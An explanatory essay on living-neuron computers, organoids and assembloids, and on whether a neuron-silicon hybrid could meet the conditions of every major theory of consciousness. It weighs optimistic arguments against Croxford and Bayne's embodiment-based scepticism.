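# Brain organoids and neuron-silicon hybrids: could they satisfy every theory of consciousness?

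## Living neurons as computers, and what theories of consciousness require

A neuron-silicon hybrid is a piece of living neural tissue joined to electronics that stimulate it and record and interpret its activity. The tissue usually grows from human stem cells, and the electronics usually give it a simple task, such as steering a figure around a video game. Engineers hope to build computers that need little power or training data, and medical researchers want to test drugs on human neurons.

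The hybrids also pose an odd problem for theories of consciousness, meaning subjective experience, or there being something it is like to be a system. Some theories tie consciousness to living matter, which a computer lacks. Others tie it to particular ways of handling information, which tissue in a dish may lack but a programmer could perhaps add. A hybrid combines living tissue with a computer, so it might meet both kinds of requirement.

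Most of the parts needed to build computers from living neurons have been around for decades, though a steady supply of human cells came later. Biologists first kept neurons alive outside the body early in the twentieth century, and chips that could record from them followed in the 1970s (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025, *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*). In the early 2000s, researchers showed that feedback could change how cultured networks of neurons behave, and soon afterwards they connected such networks to outside tasks and to robots (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Synthetic Biological Intelligence*).

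### From stem cells to tissue

A pluripotent stem cell can turn into any cell type in the body. Researchers once had to take human pluripotent stem cells from embryos, but they can now reset ordinary adult cells, typically from skin, to the same state. They can then use chemicals to steer the reset cells toward becoming neurons. The type of tissue that forms depends on the chemicals used and on whether the cells lie flat or pile up.

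In a neuronal culture, the neurons lie flat. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, describe the full method used by Cortical Labs, an Australian company that sells hybrids, and its partner Honda Research Institute Europe. The team blocks several signalling pathways so that stem cells become neurons of the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. A different protocol yields neurons of the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory. The team freezes the young neurons after 30 or 40 days, later thaws them, places a five-microlitre drop on a chip with a sticky coating, and waits another 60 days for the cells to mature and connect. Some chips first receive a layer of astrocytes, supporting cells that nourish neurons in the brain and help regulate their connections. In the finished culture, neurons connect to whichever neighbours they reach, and the live network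 they form has neither the layers of a real cortex nor separate regions linked by long-distance wiring.

A neural organoid can start from the same stem cells. Researchers let the cells clump together in suspension into a ball, which organises itself in some of the ways a developing brain does. Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues (2023), in *Organoid intelligence (OI)*, describe organoids from Johns Hopkins University that measure less than half a millimetre across and contain fewer than 100,000 cells. Each is about a three-millionth the size of a human brain. Other laboratories have grown organoids 3 to 5 millimetres wide and kept them alive for more than a year. An ordinary organoid has no blood supply, so its core tends to starve beyond that size.

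A small organoid may therefore hold fewer neurons than a flat culture, but it has the advantage of structure. Its cells pack about as densely as they do in a brain, and they can include astrocytes as well as oligodendrocytes, which wrap nerve fibres in insulating myelin. Smirnova and colleagues report that about 40% of the fibres in the Johns Hopkins organoids are myelinated, compared with 50% in the human brain.

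Which part of the brain an organoid resembles depends on how much researchers guide its cells. Adding growth factors that push all the cells toward one fate produces a single-region organoid, most often one resembling cortex. Cells left to develop on their own form an unguided organoid, in which bits of cortex may sit next to bits of hindbrain or even retina. Unguided organoids contain a wider variety of tissue, but the arrangement differs from one organoid to the next, and the regions do not line up as they would in an embryo.

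An assembloid combines tissue resembling different brain regions in an arrangement that researchers choose. They grow two or more organoids separately, say one resembling cortex and one resembling a deeper region, then put them in contact until they fuse and nerve fibres cross the border. They can also fuse an organoid with cells of another type. The aim is to imitate the modular layout of a real brain, where specialised circuits send each other signals over distance. Patel and colleagues list modular and hierarchical organisation among the features a network needs for learning, and add that engineered tissue does not yet fully reproduce it.

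### Once around the loop

To connect any of these tissues to a computer, researchers generally use a multielectrode array, a chip with a grid of tiny metal electrodes that touch the tissue. A pulse of current through an electrode makes nearby neurons fire. When nearby neurons fire without a pulse, the electrode picks up the brief change in voltage, called a spike. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues, 2026) reports that the array in the CL1, the machine that Cortical Labs sells, has 64 electrodes, 60 of them available for experiments. There are thousands of neurons on the chip for each electrode.

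In a closed loop, the tissue's activity changes the stimulation it receives next. The navigation task that Zhou and colleagues built is about as simple as closed loops get, so it makes a good worked example.

In a simulated world, an agent stands on a six-by-six grid with a piece of food, which gives off a smell that fades with distance. The software works out where the smell is strongest relative to the way the agent is facing and records this as a number *x*: −1 for left, 0 for straight ahead, and +1 for right or behind.

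The encoder, a piece of software, turns that number into a stimulation frequency *F* somewhere between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum:

*F*(*x*) = *F*min + (*F*max − *F*min) × (*x* − *x*min) / (*x*max − *x*min)

With a minimum of 4 pulses per second and a maximum of 40, which were among the settings that worked best, food on the left becomes 4 pulses per second, food straight ahead 22, and food to the right or behind 40. In the later and better layout, all the electrodes in a patch in the middle of the array deliver the same pulses at the same time. The neurons above the patch fire, and their firing may set off others further away.

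Meanwhile the chip counts spikes in three other patches, all equally far from the middle. One patch stands for moving forward, one for turning left and one for turning right. The decoder, also software, picks the action whose patch has the highest count relative to that patch's usual background activity, and the agent makes that move.

The software then scores the move as +2 for reaching the food, −0.2 for hitting a wall, and otherwise the change in the strength of the smell. If the score is above zero, the culture receives five regular bursts of pulses at 100 per second as feedback. If it is zero or below, the culture receives pulses at random places and times. The loop then begins again with the next smell reading. With the best settings, each step takes two to four seconds, and the feedback lasts twice as long as the step.

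Some groups call the two patterns of current reward and punishment, but here these words are only labels. Schottlender and colleagues explain that, in their own experiments, the reasoning for using random pulses to discourage a bad move comes from the free energy principle, a theory that networks of neurons tend to change in ways that reduce uncertainty about their input. A predictable signal should therefore leave the wiring as it is, while an unpredictable one should make it change.

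Zhou and colleagues write the chain as *y* = *d*(*b*(*e*(*x*))), where *e* is the encoder, *b* the biological network, *d* the decoder and *y* the resulting action. They kept *e* and *d* fixed during each trial, so any improvement had to come from *b*. Other designs rely more on the software. Schottlender and colleagues used a culture to distinguish handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. They first recorded how the culture responded to known examples of each digit, then trained a classifier on the recordings before closing the loop with that classifier as the decoder.

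### What organoid intelligence promised, and what is for sale

Organoid intelligence is a research programme that set out to compute with organoids instead of flat cultures. Smirnova and colleagues, who coined the term, argue first from efficiency. A human brain runs on 20 watts at most, while the Frontier supercomputer, which they estimate is about as fast, needs 21 megawatts. They proposed to grow organoids of about 10 million cells, surround them with three-dimensional shells of electrodes, and keep them alive with fine channels that carry nutrients through the tissue. They planned to add sensors and output devices next, and eventually to connect the organoids to one another and to organoids of sense organs such as the retina. The programme would include ethicists from the start.

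When they wrote, they knew of nobody who had used organoids as learning systems. They also warned that words like "sentience" and "consciousness" do not apply directly to simple cell cultures, and said they used such words only for basic functions that underlie the human capacities.

The living-neuron computers on sale in late 2026 mostly use flat cultures, so many in the field prefer the broader term "synthetic biological intelligence", which covers both flat cultures and organoids. Cortical Labs' CL1 is a self-contained box with a neuronal culture on a chip, the equipment that keeps the cells alive, and the software for running a closed loop. The company says the neurons work for up to six months. The CL1 cost $35,000 in 2025, according to National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers*, while TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells* put remote access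 at $300 a week. The company still offers both options. Organoids can also be rented. In 2025 the Swiss firm FinalSpark charged $1,000 a month for remote experiments on organoids with eight electrodes each.

Two larger installations appeared in 2026. One was a rack of 20 CL1s that the National University of Singapore showed in August. The university's medical school presents it as the prototype of a biological data centre (NUS Medicine, 2026). The school's announcement mentions "brain-like organoids", a loose description of what grows in a CL1. *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026) reports Cortical Labs' figure of 800 to 1,000 watts for a full rack, about as much as a few desktop computers use. It is unclear how much useful computing the rack does with that power, because nobody had published benchmarks for it when it opened.

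The other installation is HIVE, which links 15 CL1s. Cortical Labs presented it at the first International Conference on Organoid Intelligence, in Washington on 26 and 27 October. On a grid navigation task, the best single machine reached 40% of the maximum score, while groups of machines with separate roles reached about 80%, according to Edwards (2026), in *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers*. These are the company's own preliminary figures, as WATTBA's *Vijftien computers met menselijke hersencellen werken samen en presteren beter dan één* (2026) notes. The company also reports that the linked cultures seemed to divide up tasks without being taught to, but the best score came when researchers had split the task between groups. Each culture stays in its own box and is connected to the others only through electronics, so HIVE is not a single piece of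 tissue.

Published figures for the number of neurons in a CL1 differ by a factor of four. Schottlender and colleagues and IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) both give about 800,000. The "16 million" neurons reported for the Singapore rack are based on that figure. The company's own figure is 200,000, which appears in its video of a CL1 playing the shooting game Doom and is quoted in Tom's Hardware's *‘200,000 living human neurons’ on a microchip demonstrated playing Doom*. It also matches the total used by Zhou and colleagues, who put 100,000 cortical and 100,000 hippocampal neurons on each mixed chip and left out the hippocampal ones on others. The larger figure may well come from DishBrain, the company's earlier system, to which Data Center Dynamics' *Australian startup Cortical Labs unveils world's first commercial biological computer* attributes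 800,000 human and mouse neurons.

By the company's figure, the Singapore rack holds around 4 million neurons and HIVE around 3 million, while a human brain has about 86 billion. The true counts for the two systems may be lower, because the figure is based on the number of cells placed on each chip, and some presumably die before the culture matures.

### Six theories and their conditions

No theory of consciousness is generally accepted. Six theories, or families of theories, matter most for hybrids, and they require quite different things of a system.

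The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a physical system's irreducible causal power over itself. Roughly, the system's present state has to constrain its own past and future in a way that would be lost if the system were cut into parts. A quantity called phi measures this irreducibility. Under IIT, only the system's physical wiring matters, regardless of what program it is running.

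Recurrent processing theory grew out of research on vision by another neuroscientist, Victor Lamme. When an image reaches the eye, activity sweeps from early stages of the visual system to later ones. Lamme holds that this first sweep is unconscious and that the perception becomes conscious when later stages send signals back to earlier ones. The theory therefore requires a conscious system to have stages of perceptual processing with loops between them.

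According to global workspace theory, first proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars, a mind runs many specialised processes in parallel, most of them unconsciously. A content becomes conscious when it wins the competition for a shared channel of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all these processes at once. On this account, a conscious system needs both specialised processes to receive the broadcast and a channel limited enough that contents must compete for it.

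According to higher-order theories, such as that of the philosopher David Rosenthal, a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in it. On this view, a creature that registered red, and even acted on it, would not experience red unless it also represented itself as seeing red.

According to embodied theories, experience depends on having a body and acting with it. Milder versions require a sensorimotor loop, in which the system's movements change what it senses next. Stronger versions require a body whose internal condition the system must sense and regulate to stay alive.

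Biological naturalism, a term from the philosopher John Searle, is the view that consciousness depends on properties of living systems and not on computation alone. On this view, simulating a brain would not make a computer conscious, just as simulating a storm does not make it wet. Its proponents disagree about which properties matter. The biochemistry of neurons may be enough, or consciousness may also require the metabolism and self-maintenance of a whole organism.

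### The question

An ordinary computer may meet some of these conditions. A programmer can write software that has feedback between stages of processing, a workspace that broadcasts to specialised modules, and a module that tracks the system's own states. Whether a given program does these things in the sense the theorists intend is open to dispute, but nothing about silicon rules it out. A computer that controls a robot may also satisfy the milder embodied theories. An ordinary computer does not satisfy biological naturalism, because no part of it is alive. It also fails IIT, or nearly so, because defenders of that theory hold that the circuits of a conventional processor integrate very little information, whatever software they run.

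An isolated organoid has close to the opposite profile. It consists of living human cells, which is enough for biological naturalism on the more permissive reading. Its neurons excite and inhibit one another in dense physical loops, so it plausibly has some of the integration that IIT requires. But it has no senses or muscles, so it can't perceive or act. Recurrent processing theory concerns perception, so feedback without perception is at best half of what it requires. There is also no good reason to think that a few millimetres of unstimulated tissue contains a workspace or represents its own states.

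A hybrid seems able to combine tissue and software so that each supplies what the other lacks. The tissue would supply living cells and physical feedback, and the closed loop would supply a world to sense and act in, even if that world is only a six-by-six grid. Today's encoders and decoders are simple, but engineers could add a workspace, or a monitor that reads the tissue's state and sends it back to the tissue as further stimulation.

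Even if each of the six conditions is met by some part of a system of this kind, it does not follow that any single thing meets all six. For example, the tissue might satisfy biological naturalism while a program running beside it satisfies global workspace theory.

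## The case that a neuron-silicon hybrid could satisfy every theory

The best hope of getting one thing to meet all six sets of conditions is to put as much as possible into the tissue and leave the software little to do. An optimist could argue in four steps that this is achievable:

1. Many objections to conscious computers concern the hardware, which is not alive and whose circuits integrate too little information.
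2. Living neurons are not open to those objections.
3. Engineers can add whatever functions cultured neurons lack, by joining tissue from several brain regions, closing the loop with a world, and giving the system a body.
4. Nothing prevents engineers from doing all of this in one system.

The conclusion is that a single neuron-silicon hybrid could satisfy the conditions of every major theory of consciousness.

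This argument is a reconstruction. Its four steps come from writers with different aims, none of whom defends all four, and several would reject the conclusion. The conclusion is only that a hybrid could satisfy every theory, with no estimate of when that might happen.

### Where the steps come from

Sceptics of conscious AI often focus on hardware. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Tononi, the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Ned Block called consciousness in AI "extraordinarily unlikely", but only for digital systems built on silicon. Mitchell (2026), in *Could AI become conscious?*, agrees with them about today's systems but thinks they go too far about future ones.

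One of their arguments, however, still applies when neurons replace silicon. They say that intelligence and consciousness are different, so clever behaviour is weak evidence of experience. The philosopher Matthew Owen told Undark (2025) that cultured neurons learn in the sense that an algorithm learns which videos a person likes, or that a grapevine learns to grow up a trellis. If he is right, a culture's skill at Doom is no better evidence of experience than a chess program's skill at chess.

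Seth, a leading biological naturalist, gives some support to the idea that living neurons escape the hardware objections. According to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, he remains open to conscious AI in systems that are "in some relevant sense alive", which may or may not cover neurons on a chip. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives another reason to think neurons matter. Processes at every scale in a brain, from ion channels to brain-wide rhythms, are so tightly coupled that a change at one scale alters the entire computation. Consciousness may need this style of computing, whatever the material. Networks of living neurons already compute this way, whereas digital chips are designed to keep their levels separate.

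But avoiding an objection to silicon isn't enough to make a hybrid conscious. Harris, McGivern and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural organoids and AI*, point to brain tissue that surgeons remove from patients and researchers keep for study. These pieces can be much larger than organoids, with mature cells and a developed structure, and they may even have formed memories. Hardly anyone thinks they are conscious. Someone optimistic about hybrids could reply that this tissue has the right cells in the wrong arrangement. *Human brain slice cultures* notes that most slices lack long-range connections, including the loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The reply is fair, but it depends almost entirely on the claim that engineers can add what is missing.

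Lavazza (2021), in *‘Consciousnessoids’*, comes close to proposing this. The idea is to build assembloids with whatever structure and connections a given theory requires, such as a minimal version of the network behind a global workspace, and use them to test the theory. Lavazza does not predict that they would be conscious, and points out that they could not tell anyone if they were. Izhiman, Anamala and colleagues (2026), in *Recreating the human brain*, go further on one point, arguing that assembloids with sensory and motor parts already challenge the objection that neural tissue in a dish has no body.

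Experiments also provide some evidence that joining pieces of tissue adds a function. *Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish* (Starr, 2026) describes a study from Yoshiho Ikeuchi's group at the University of Tokyo. The team put one, two or three organoids on a chip and gave those that shared a chip more than two weeks to grow connections. Every day for another two weeks, it stimulated two sites 100 times each. In the three-organoid networks, the two sites were on different organoids and the team recorded from the third. At first, a machine-learning program could identify which site had been stimulated only about half the time, because the team had picked sites with similar responses. After this training, the responses in the third organoid became easier to tell apart, while those of single organoids and pairs did not. The added function is small, and the team needed the program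 to detect it.

The claim that one system could combine all of this has the fewest defenders. The bioethicist Insoo Hyun, quoted by Zimmer (2025) in the New York Times, worries that large arrays of organoids built for computing might spontaneously gain some features of a human brain, and considers them the most likely candidates for consciousness. The neuroscientist Lucia Melloni doubts that any organoid is conscious now, but finds it conceivable that one will be, because the technology is moving so fast. Weiler (2026), in *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen*, reports that Melloni and Stanislas Dehaene, who developed the neural version of global workspace theory, have proposed a way to test organoids for consciousness. Neither Hyun nor Melloni argues that one system could satisfy every theory.

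### A full hybrid, part by part

Suppose a laboratory grows organoids resembling the retina, the thalamus, several areas of cortex, the striatum (a deep region that helps select actions) and the spinal cord. It fuses them in roughly the order a brain connects them, then adds blood-vessel tissue and pumps oxygenated fluid through the vessels. It implants soft mesh electrodes early, so that the tissue grows around them.

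The tissue then gets a robot body. The robot's camera projects light onto the retinal part, its touch sensors stimulate other parts, and activity in the spinal part drives its legs. For several years the robot explores a building, looks for its charger and tries to avoid falling down the stairs. The software mostly translates signals between the robot and the tissue.

| Theory | What is meant to satisfy it |
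|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | Dense two-way wiring within and between the fused regions |
| Recurrent processing theory | Visual signals that travel from retina to thalamus to cortex, with later cortical areas sending signals back to earlier ones |
| Global workspace theory | Long-range fibres of limited capacity, for which the regions compete and which carry the winning content to all of them |
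| Higher-order theory | A further cortical area, or a software monitor, that represents what the perceptual areas are doing |
| Embodied theories | Movements that change what the tissue senses next and, for the stronger versions, a supply of oxygen and sugar that depends on the robot staying charged |
| Biological naturalism | Living, metabolising human neurons |

Many of the parts for such a hybrid already exist. Izhiman and colleagues review an assembloid in which retinal fibres grow toward thalamic tissue, another in which cortical tissue makes muscle contract through spinal cord tissue, and a third that fuses brain tissue with blood vessels. Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford joined four organoids into the pathway that carries pain signals from skin to cortex. According to Zimmer, when the team applied capsaicin, the molecule that makes chillies hot, signals travelled along the whole pathway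 and the four organoids fired in synchrony. *Biotechnical Multiscale Engineering of Scaffolds for Stem Cell and Organoid Research* describes stretchable mesh electrodes that record from inside an organoid as it develops.

In *Non-genetic neuromodulation with graphene optoelectronic actuators*, researchers connected a cortical organoid to a four-legged robot in a closed loop. When the robot's laser sensor detected an obstacle about 25 centimetres ahead, it triggered a fixed pattern of light pulses that stimulated the organoid, and the organoid's activity fed into the control of the robot. The pulses signalled that there was an obstacle but carried no information about what it looked like.

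Each of these pieces lacks something that another one has. According to Izhiman and colleagues, the thalamus-cortex assembloid has no sensory input, the one that moves muscle lacks sensory feedback and blood vessels, and the one with blood vessels has no circulation. The visual one does not yet have a working map of the visual field. The wiring between parts is also hard to reproduce across assembloids, and the imagined hybrid needs many more parts. So "nothing prevents it" is true only in the sense that no known law of biology rules it out.

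Some entries in the table are better supported than others. Any culture contains living cells, and the robot experiment is at least a crude sensorimotor loop. Sensing an internal condition is harder. A robot has no organs to sense, and *The sixth sense of the brain* finds little direct evidence so far connecting organoids to the circuits a brain uses to sense the body's organs.

The workspace and the higher-order area are the weakest parts of the case, because nobody knows how to grow either from neurons. A programmer could write simple versions of both, but they would run in silicon, so they wouldn't satisfy anyone who objects to silicon. The case therefore depends on the tissue developing both functions on its own.

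### Natural progression

In *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025) support that hope with an argument about organoids that aren't connected to robots or computers. Once a heart organoid is mature enough, it starts to beat on its own. Brain organoids also organise themselves. Researchers start the process, but the cells' genetic programme soon takes over, and the neurons form networks and begin firing in rhythms. Better scaffolds and nutrients remove obstacles to this growth but do not direct it. Wood and colleagues conclude that developing organoids probably already have an "intrinsic active potency" for consciousness, a built-in tendency that will express itself unless something stops it.

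Wood and colleagues then shift the burden of proof to sceptics, who usually ask for evidence that organoids will become conscious. They ask sceptics to explain why organoids would go on acquiring one brain function after another but never acquire consciousness. They add that researchers justify using organoids by saying that they copy the development of a human brain, which becomes conscious at some point as it develops. Researchers who rely on this similarity cannot simply dismiss the possibility that organoids will too.

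They report that gene activity in organoids can match that of a fetal brain up to about 24 weeks after conception. Fibres from the thalamus connect with the cortex between 24 and 28 weeks. Some researchers think a fetus needs those connections to feel pain, so organoids may be near an important threshold.

Wood and colleagues restrict the argument to tissue with several brain regions, meaning unguided organoids and assembloids, because a single region may lack the integration that some theories require. This restriction excludes the flat cultures in a CL1. It also fits poorly with some of their evidence. They cite electrical rhythms in organoids that resemble those of premature babies, but a well-known study of such rhythms, which Lavazza describes, used cortical organoids. Cortical organoids are closer to the single-region type that Wood and colleagues exclude.

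Wood and colleagues also overstate how strongly the theories support consciousness in organoids. They argue that most current theories, including Baars's global workspace theory, predict that organoids will probably develop consciousness. *Brain Organoid Computing* (2025) names IIT as the only widely acknowledged theory under which organoids would be conscious to any degree. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a broadcast. Wood and colleagues point to activity that spreads across widely connected networks, but in global workspace theory a broadcast carries content that has won a competition, and a wave of firing need not carry any content.

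A deeper problem with the comparison to the heart is that beating and pumping blood have different requirements. A single heart muscle cell will beat by itself in a dish, so a ball of them beats too. Pumping also takes chambers and valves in the right arrangement and a circulation to pump into, so a heart organoid can beat for as long as it lives without circulating any blood. If consciousness is like beating, neurons will produce it as they mature, but if it is like pumping, it depends on how the parts fit together and what they connect to. Nearly all the theories in the table put consciousness closer to pumping, and the only exception is the most permissive biological naturalism.

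Henry Greely, a law professor at Stanford who works with organoid researchers, makes a similar point in Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026). He argues that organoids lack the right architecture, and that nobody would mistake a broom closet for a skyscraper. Wood and colleagues could answer that organoids are still growing. But a brain in an embryo grows among neighbouring tissues that send it chemical signals, with a blood supply and, later, input from eyes and skin. Izhiman and colleagues note that organoids grown separately and then fused miss the native cues that guide development. An organoid that never forms a thalamus lacks something it needs to form one, and someone would have to supply it.

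What tissue can do without such help is partly an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. The best support for Wood and colleagues comes from Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard, where some organoids have lived for seven years. Zimmer reports that they kept maturing without outside stimulation, and that neurons in a five-year-old organoid resemble those of a child of about the same age. Cottier's *‘Mini brains’ kept alive for years appear to age like real brains* describes the same broad pattern. So neurons seem to mature on their own timetable. But the maturity of the cells does not show that the tissue acquires the layout of a brain, and Arlotta insists that organoids are not brains.

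Transplant results suggest that an organoid's surroundings matter too. The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids flourish in emptied mouse cortex* (2026) reports that human organoids did well inside living mice. *Integrating living biomaterials into neuroelectronic systems* describes grafted organoids that respond when the host animal senses something and whose rhythms synchronize with those of nearby brain tissue. A host seems to provide much that an ordinary dish does not, although engineers may learn to provide some of it.

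Wood and colleagues are right that nobody knows enough to say organoid consciousness is impossible. But it may still be unlikely, and moving the burden of proof does not make it more likely. They concede that even fully mature networks might be "empty houses" that work like the networks of a conscious brain but have no experience inside.

Once researchers have to supply blood, senses, a body and a suitable arrangement of regions, the outcome depends on whether they supply the right ones, so "natural progression" is no longer a separate reason for confidence. But fetal brains wire up a workspace, if there is such a thing, without an engineer, so tissue with the right neighbours and inputs might do so too. This more modest argument still makes the imagined hybrid a better candidate than the isolated organoids Wood and colleagues had in mind.

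### Software on living tissue

Rather than grow the functions, researchers could take software that already has them and run it on neurons. In *Artificial Biological Intelligence*, Tait calls this "software running on wetware". Tait reasons that if the case against conscious AI is about hardware, it should not apply to a large language model running in biological tissue.

Tait expects the tissue to grow quickly. A chip with 500 times as many neurons as the one that played Doom would have 400 million, about as many as some owls, or 100 million by Cortical Labs' lower count. Tait estimates that language models grew by a similar factor between late 2022 and early 2026. But the number of neurons is a poor guide to what they do, as the example of surgically removed tissue shows.

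Tait doubts that any of this would persuade the critics, and expects them to start asking for a body, an evolutionary history or a culture. Tait regards such demands as special pleading to keep consciousness for creatures like us. Critics do ask for some of these things, but that charge is unfair to many of them. *From cacophony to hierarchy* explains that Searle compared consciousness in the brain to digestion in the stomach. Someone who thinks that way has always cared about what the cells are doing, and never believed that stomach cells in a dish could digest food.

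The phrase "running on" is also misleading, because no software runs on the neurons in existing hybrids. Doom runs on an ordinary computer while the culture influences the player's moves. If someone connected a language model to a CL1, the model would still run on silicon.

If engineers used neurons as switches, with electrodes forcing each cell to fire or stay silent exactly as the model's arithmetic required, the software really would run on living neurons. A functionalist, who thinks mental states depend on the roles they play and not on what plays them, could accept this system, but a functionalist doesn't object to silicon either. For everyone else, the problem is that the computation doesn't depend on the neurons being alive, because every step would stay the same if each neuron were replaced with a transistor.

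*Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) presents a thought experiment based on existing techniques. Neuroscientists can already record and trigger spikes in single neurons and small networks. In the thought experiment, they record every spike in a person's brain during an experience, then replay the pattern by forcing each neuron to fire at the recorded time. The activity would be identical, but the neurons would no longer be making one another fire.

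Owen describes a view on which consciousness simply is a pattern of brain activity, so copying the pattern into an organoid would make the organoid conscious. Anyone who doubts that the forced replay would be conscious has reason to reject that view, or at least to add that the neurons must produce the pattern themselves. IIT requires something like this because it emphasizes causal power.

So the optimist needs neurons to *realise* the relevant functions through their own activity, with signals passing across their own synapses. Such tissue would avoid the objections to silicon. But if *From cacophony to hierarchy* is right about biological computation, the tissue would not be running software in the usual sense, because living tissue has no separate level of software onto which a program could be copied.

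Even then, the tissue would also have to carry out the right computations. *Does neural computation feel like something?* points out that neurons realise every level of the brain's computation, but only some levels give rise to experience. Engineers might train the tissue to give the same answers as a language model, but that training would not determine how the tissue computes them, so it might lack a workspace or any representation of its own states.

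## The case that cultured tissue lacks a body and representations

Tissue could give all the right answers without representing anything. Croxford and Bayne (2024) base half of their argument in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* on a version of this worry. The other half is that a conscious brain needs to have had a body. Their argument concerns "disembodied" neural organoids, which have no sensory input and no way to act. Most organoids fit this description. They conclude that nobody has good reason to treat such tissue as a serious candidate for consciousness, though they don't claim to prove that it is unconscious.

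### Why they do not start from a theory

To find out whether an organoid is conscious, Tononi and Christof Koch, another leading defender of IIT, recommend picking the best theory of consciousness and applying it. A common objection is that a good theory must count conscious things as conscious and exclude everything else, so no one could recognise one without already knowing which things are conscious.

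Croxford and Bayne think this complaint proves less than it seems to, because researchers can start with a rough list of conscious things, build a theory that fits it, use the theory to correct the list, and repeat. Croxford and Bayne take this idea from the philosopher Hasok Chang, who studied how scientists developed the thermometer.

Croxford and Bayne don't start from a theory, mainly because there are too many. A review they cite lists 22 neurobiological theories, and the number seems to be growing. A verdict based on any one theory will convince only people who already accept that theory. IIT's defenders try to get around this by deriving their theory from axioms about experience that they consider self-evident. Croxford and Bayne doubt that the axioms are self-evident and point out that biologists and psychologists don't justify theories this way.

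Tests that don't depend on a theory of consciousness don't help much either. Doctors can ask an unresponsive patient to imagine something, or play an unexpected sound, and look for a response in the brain, but an organoid can't follow instructions or hear. Researchers could stimulate an organoid and measure how complex its response is, but nobody knows what score would indicate consciousness in tissue so unlike a brain.

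Croxford and Bayne therefore look for constraints, meaning conditions that rival theories should all accept even though they disagree about almost everything else.

### Experience and digestion

Some philosophers hold that the physical basis of an experience can extend beyond the brain into the body and its surroundings. Croxford and Bayne set this view aside because it would count against consciousness in organoids only if the basis had to extend beyond the brain.

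Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, argue that a brain needs a body to be conscious. They oppose the view, which Ned Block calls orthodox, that a brain in the right state would have the matching experience even without a body, however it got into that state. They argue that to keep a brain working normally in a vat, engineers would have to adjust its blood supply from moment to moment as different neurons became active, and change its stimulation with every movement it tried to make, just as a view changes when the eyes move. A machine that did all this would regulate itself and control its own senses and movements, so it would be a "surrogate body" rather than a vat.

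On their view, perceiving is a relation between an organism and its world. A brain without a body or a world therefore perceives nothing, even if its internal states are exactly what they would have been with both. Thompson and Cosmelli compare it to a stomach outside a body that goes through all the internal states of digestion without digesting anything. Searle's comparison with digestion was about what the cells do, whereas this one is about what the organ is connected to.

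If they are right, a disembodied organoid cannot be conscious. Croxford and Bayne would welcome that conclusion, but they don't rest their case on it. Although seeing a tree requires a tree and hallucinating one doesn't, many philosophers think both experiences consist in representing the world as containing a tree. If so, experience isn't much like digestion. Dreams, mental images and thoughts look even less like relations to one's surroundings, so an organoid that couldn't perceive might still have experiences of another kind.

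This reply works better against the claim about perception than against the rest of the view. Thompson and Cosmelli hold that dreaming and imagining are also ways in which a living body regulates itself. They mainly want to explain why a creature is conscious at all, and most brain experiments don't address that, because the volunteers are already awake and able to report what they see. But their view is contested, and Croxford and Bayne want a premise that nearly everyone would grant.

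### The embodiment constraint

They settle on the premise that "only a brain with a history of embodiment and sensorimotor interaction" with the world is a serious candidate for consciousness. This constraint leaves open where consciousness is located. It could be entirely in the brain, as long as that brain has had a body.

Croxford and Bayne try to show that even mind-brain identity theorists, whose view seems to allow for conscious organoids, should accept this. According to identity theory, a pain is a particular pattern of brain activity. An organoid has something like brain activity, but that isn't enough, because many brain states involve no experience, including those of epileptic seizures and dreamless sleep. Identity theorists have to say which states are the right ones, and they can learn that only from brains they know to be conscious. All of those brains have belonged to organisms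 that sensed and moved. Croxford and Bayne compare this to reading. Someone who had never seen text could conceivably have a brain that was able to read, but in practice all readers have spent a long time looking at words.

This pattern alone cannot show that the body matters, because conscious brains have other things in common, such as a blood supply. Croxford and Bayne get more support from how brains develop. Genes lay down the initial wiring, and activity from the senses and muscles then prunes some connections and strengthens others. People born with cataracts in both eyes who have them removed after the age of 10 never gain sharp vision and struggle to perceive shapes. People who develop cataracts as adults can have them removed decades later and see normally straight away. An organoid gets no such shaping, so Croxford and Bayne think it is unlikely ever to develop the organisation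 that consciousness needs.

The cataract cases show that a brain needs input to see well, but not that it needs input to be conscious, since the patients had their other senses and were conscious all along. To get from the first claim to the second, Croxford and Bayne rely on how complete an organoid's isolation is, but nobody has been able to study a human brain that was isolated from the start.

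Wood and colleagues note that researchers doubted human brain development could happen outside an embryo until organoids showed it could. They say organoids already contain markers of regions that scientists associate with consciousness, even without sensory input, but concede that these markers are scattered and that the tissue lacks a brain's layers and large-scale structure. If Croxford and Bayne are right, we would expect those features to be missing, though their absence could have other explanations.

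### Dreams, electrodes and islands

Dreams look like a counterexample, because the sleeping brain produces experiences while largely cut off from the senses and muscles. *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) describes more extreme cases. At some doses, the anaesthetic ketamine blocks signals from both the body and the outside world, yet patients can have vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences. In severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, which attacks the nerves outside the brain, paralysis can be so complete that the patient appears brain-dead. Some people who recovered remembered being vividly conscious while paralysed.

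Croxford and Bayne reply that all of these brains had spent years connected to a body. Their constraint requires a history of interaction but doesn't require the interaction to continue.

They say much the same about direct stimulation. An electric current applied to the cortex can make a person see or hear something without signals from the eyes or ears. Activity in the fusiform face area, a region involved in recognising faces, is sometimes called sufficient for the experience of seeing a face. But in those cases the region is part of a working brain. Nobody has evidence that it would produce an experience if it were cut out and stimulated in a dish.

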